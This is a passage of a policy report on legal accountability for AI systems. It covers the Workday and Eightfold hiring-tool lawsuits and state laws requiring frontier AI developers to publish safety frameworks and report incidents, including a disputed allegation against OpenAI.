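Discrimination lawsuits can also hold companies responsible for hiring software and make them disclose how it works. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday in a California federal court in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

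Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent, which would make it directly liable. New York's audit law places no duties on vendors. Epstein Becker Green reports that Workday has more than 11,500 clients, including over 60% of the Fortune 500, so a single judgment could affect far more applicants than one employer's audit.

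The court allowed the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action in May 2025. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot sue over unintended effects under the federal age discrimination law. New York's bias audits do not cover age, so an employer could publish perfect impact ratios for a tool that screened out most applicants over 50.

Judge Lin largely refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint that June. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) presents the ruling as a warning to employers. Lin held that California's civil rights law may apply even to jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools in California. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports her objection that Workday's position would expose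 it to the laws of every state and of countries around the world.

Plaintiffs can also use a lawsuit to obtain information that no notice contains. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the plaintiffs can seek data on how the tools treated applicants. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege may protect some of the bias tests that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction. Facts about the tools' performance are not privileged, so the plaintiffs' experts could calculate their own results.

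This ruling may encourage companies to test their software through lawyers and keep the findings private. It also shows why raw data can be more useful than a finished audit. A plaintiff with the applicants' records can choose which groups and jobs to compare, while a reader of a New York audit has to accept the auditor's choices. But the public may learn less than the plaintiffs, because courts often keep companies' commercial data confidential.

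More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Few rejected applicants could sustain a case for that long. The suit suggests that courts will consider holding a vendor liable, but it is weaker evidence that Workday's software is biased or that applicants have benefited.

In a newer case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, two applicants make a claim that does not require proof of bias. They argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. If so, federal law would require Eightfold and its customers to tell applicants about the reports and let them dispute errors. An applicant cannot use Eightfold's published bias audits to learn or correct her own score. Eightfold denies the allegations and says that it uses data supplied by candidates and customers. The court heard Eightfold's request to dismiss the case in August 2026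 and had not ruled by about the start of September.

### Disclosure by developers of the most capable models

Some newer laws require disclosure from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than decisions about individuals. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York State's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

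SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours for incident reports.

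These laws avoid much of the uncertainty over coverage that makes New York City's audits hard to count. Only a few companies are large enough to be covered, and outsiders can usually name them, so it would be obvious if one published no framework. Incident reports go to a government office, so the system does not depend on the public noticing problems and complaining. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information that the hiring laws lack.

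Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the law sets no maximum level of risk, much as Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. SB 53 also does not require an independent audit. Its main advantage over the city's law is that the developer must follow the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework.

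There is little evidence of compliance so far. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

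The allegation did not establish a violation. The design allowed the Midas Project to compare OpenAI's conduct with a public commitment, but it also allowed OpenAI to write that commitment and argue for a narrow reading of it. A developer that fears such disputes may also write vaguer promises next time.

Other lawmakers have required or proposed outside audits. Illinois's new Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires yearly audits by independent third parties, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on US state laws. In Congress, a draft bill released in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to disclose information, undergo outside audits and protect whistleblowers. These audits could have the same problems as New York's if developers choose and pay the auditors and control what the auditors see.

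The draft would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years, which could displace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still regulate how employers use AI, so Epstein Becker Green expects Local Law 144 and the newer state employment laws to survive if Congress passes the bill as drafted.
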